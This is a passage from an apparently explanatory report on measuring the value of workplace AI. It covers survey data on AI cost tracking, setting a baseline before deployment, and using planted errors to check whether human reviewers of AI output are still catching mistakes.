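The Tokenomics Foundation also plans a framework for measuring value, starting with the share of work that AI completes without human involvement, compared with what the process costs today. This share should be reported with an error rate, because a firm that targeted the share alone could raise it to 100% simply by ending human review.

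Surveys suggest that few organisations record human time alongside their AI spending.

- FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,192 people, mostly specialists in managing technology costs. It found that 98% managed AI spending, but only 28% included labour costs or planned to. Labour covers far more than reviewing AI, so the share that counts reviewers is probably lower still.
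- Futurum Research surveyed people who make decisions about AI platforms in the first half of 2026. It found that 36% tracked the cost per request and 15% tracked how efficiently they used tokens. It published these figures alongside a brief produced with Google Cloud, which sells AI computing.
- In a September 2026 survey called State of Tokenomics, 43% named proving the value of AI as a challenge, more than named any other. Organisations where somebody clearly owned AI economics were 3.7 times more likely to show value to their chief financial officer, according to the FinOps Foundation. Better-run organisations may simply do both.

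MGO cites a Gartner survey of 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue, in which 75% of functional leaders named productivity as a goal for AI. Many of those organisations won't be able to tell whether they met that goal if they record the time AI saves but not the time people spend checking its output.

### Before deployment and after

The best time to measure the old process is before the AI system replaces it. A useful baseline includes the minutes per case, the checks people already make, the number of cases, the backlog and the error rate. The organisation needs a record of existing checks to tell how much of its review is new, and the human error rate to avoid expecting the AI to make no errors. If people get 2% of cases wrong, a sample of 1,000 cases would put the rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

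The FinOps Foundation recommends measuring an AI application for 30 to 60 days before setting its budget. A similar period seems sensible for measuring the old process, though a firm with busy and quiet seasons may need longer. Keeping some cases on the old process for a while also helps. If MGO's team had kept a random fifth of its invoices on the old process, it could have compared how long the two groups took, despite the other changes it was making.

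MGO recommends reassessing a deployed system whenever its purpose, provider, model, data, permissions or scale changes. Gartner predicted in May 2026 that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would restrict or withdraw autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered after incidents. MGO rightly warns against reading this forecast as a failure rate.

The firm should also decide in advance which results would change the amount of review. In the running example, a review pays for itself if reviewers correctly catch an error in more than 3% of the cases they open. They do so in 8.4% of the riskiest 1,000 cases. Suppose that figure falls to 1.5%. If reviewers still catch 70% of planted errors, the AI has improved, and the firm can review fewer cases. If they now catch only 12.5% of planted errors, the AI is probably as unreliable as before and the reviewers have stopped noticing. The firm should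 then fix the review instead of cutting it, because careful review of these cases would still save more than it costs.
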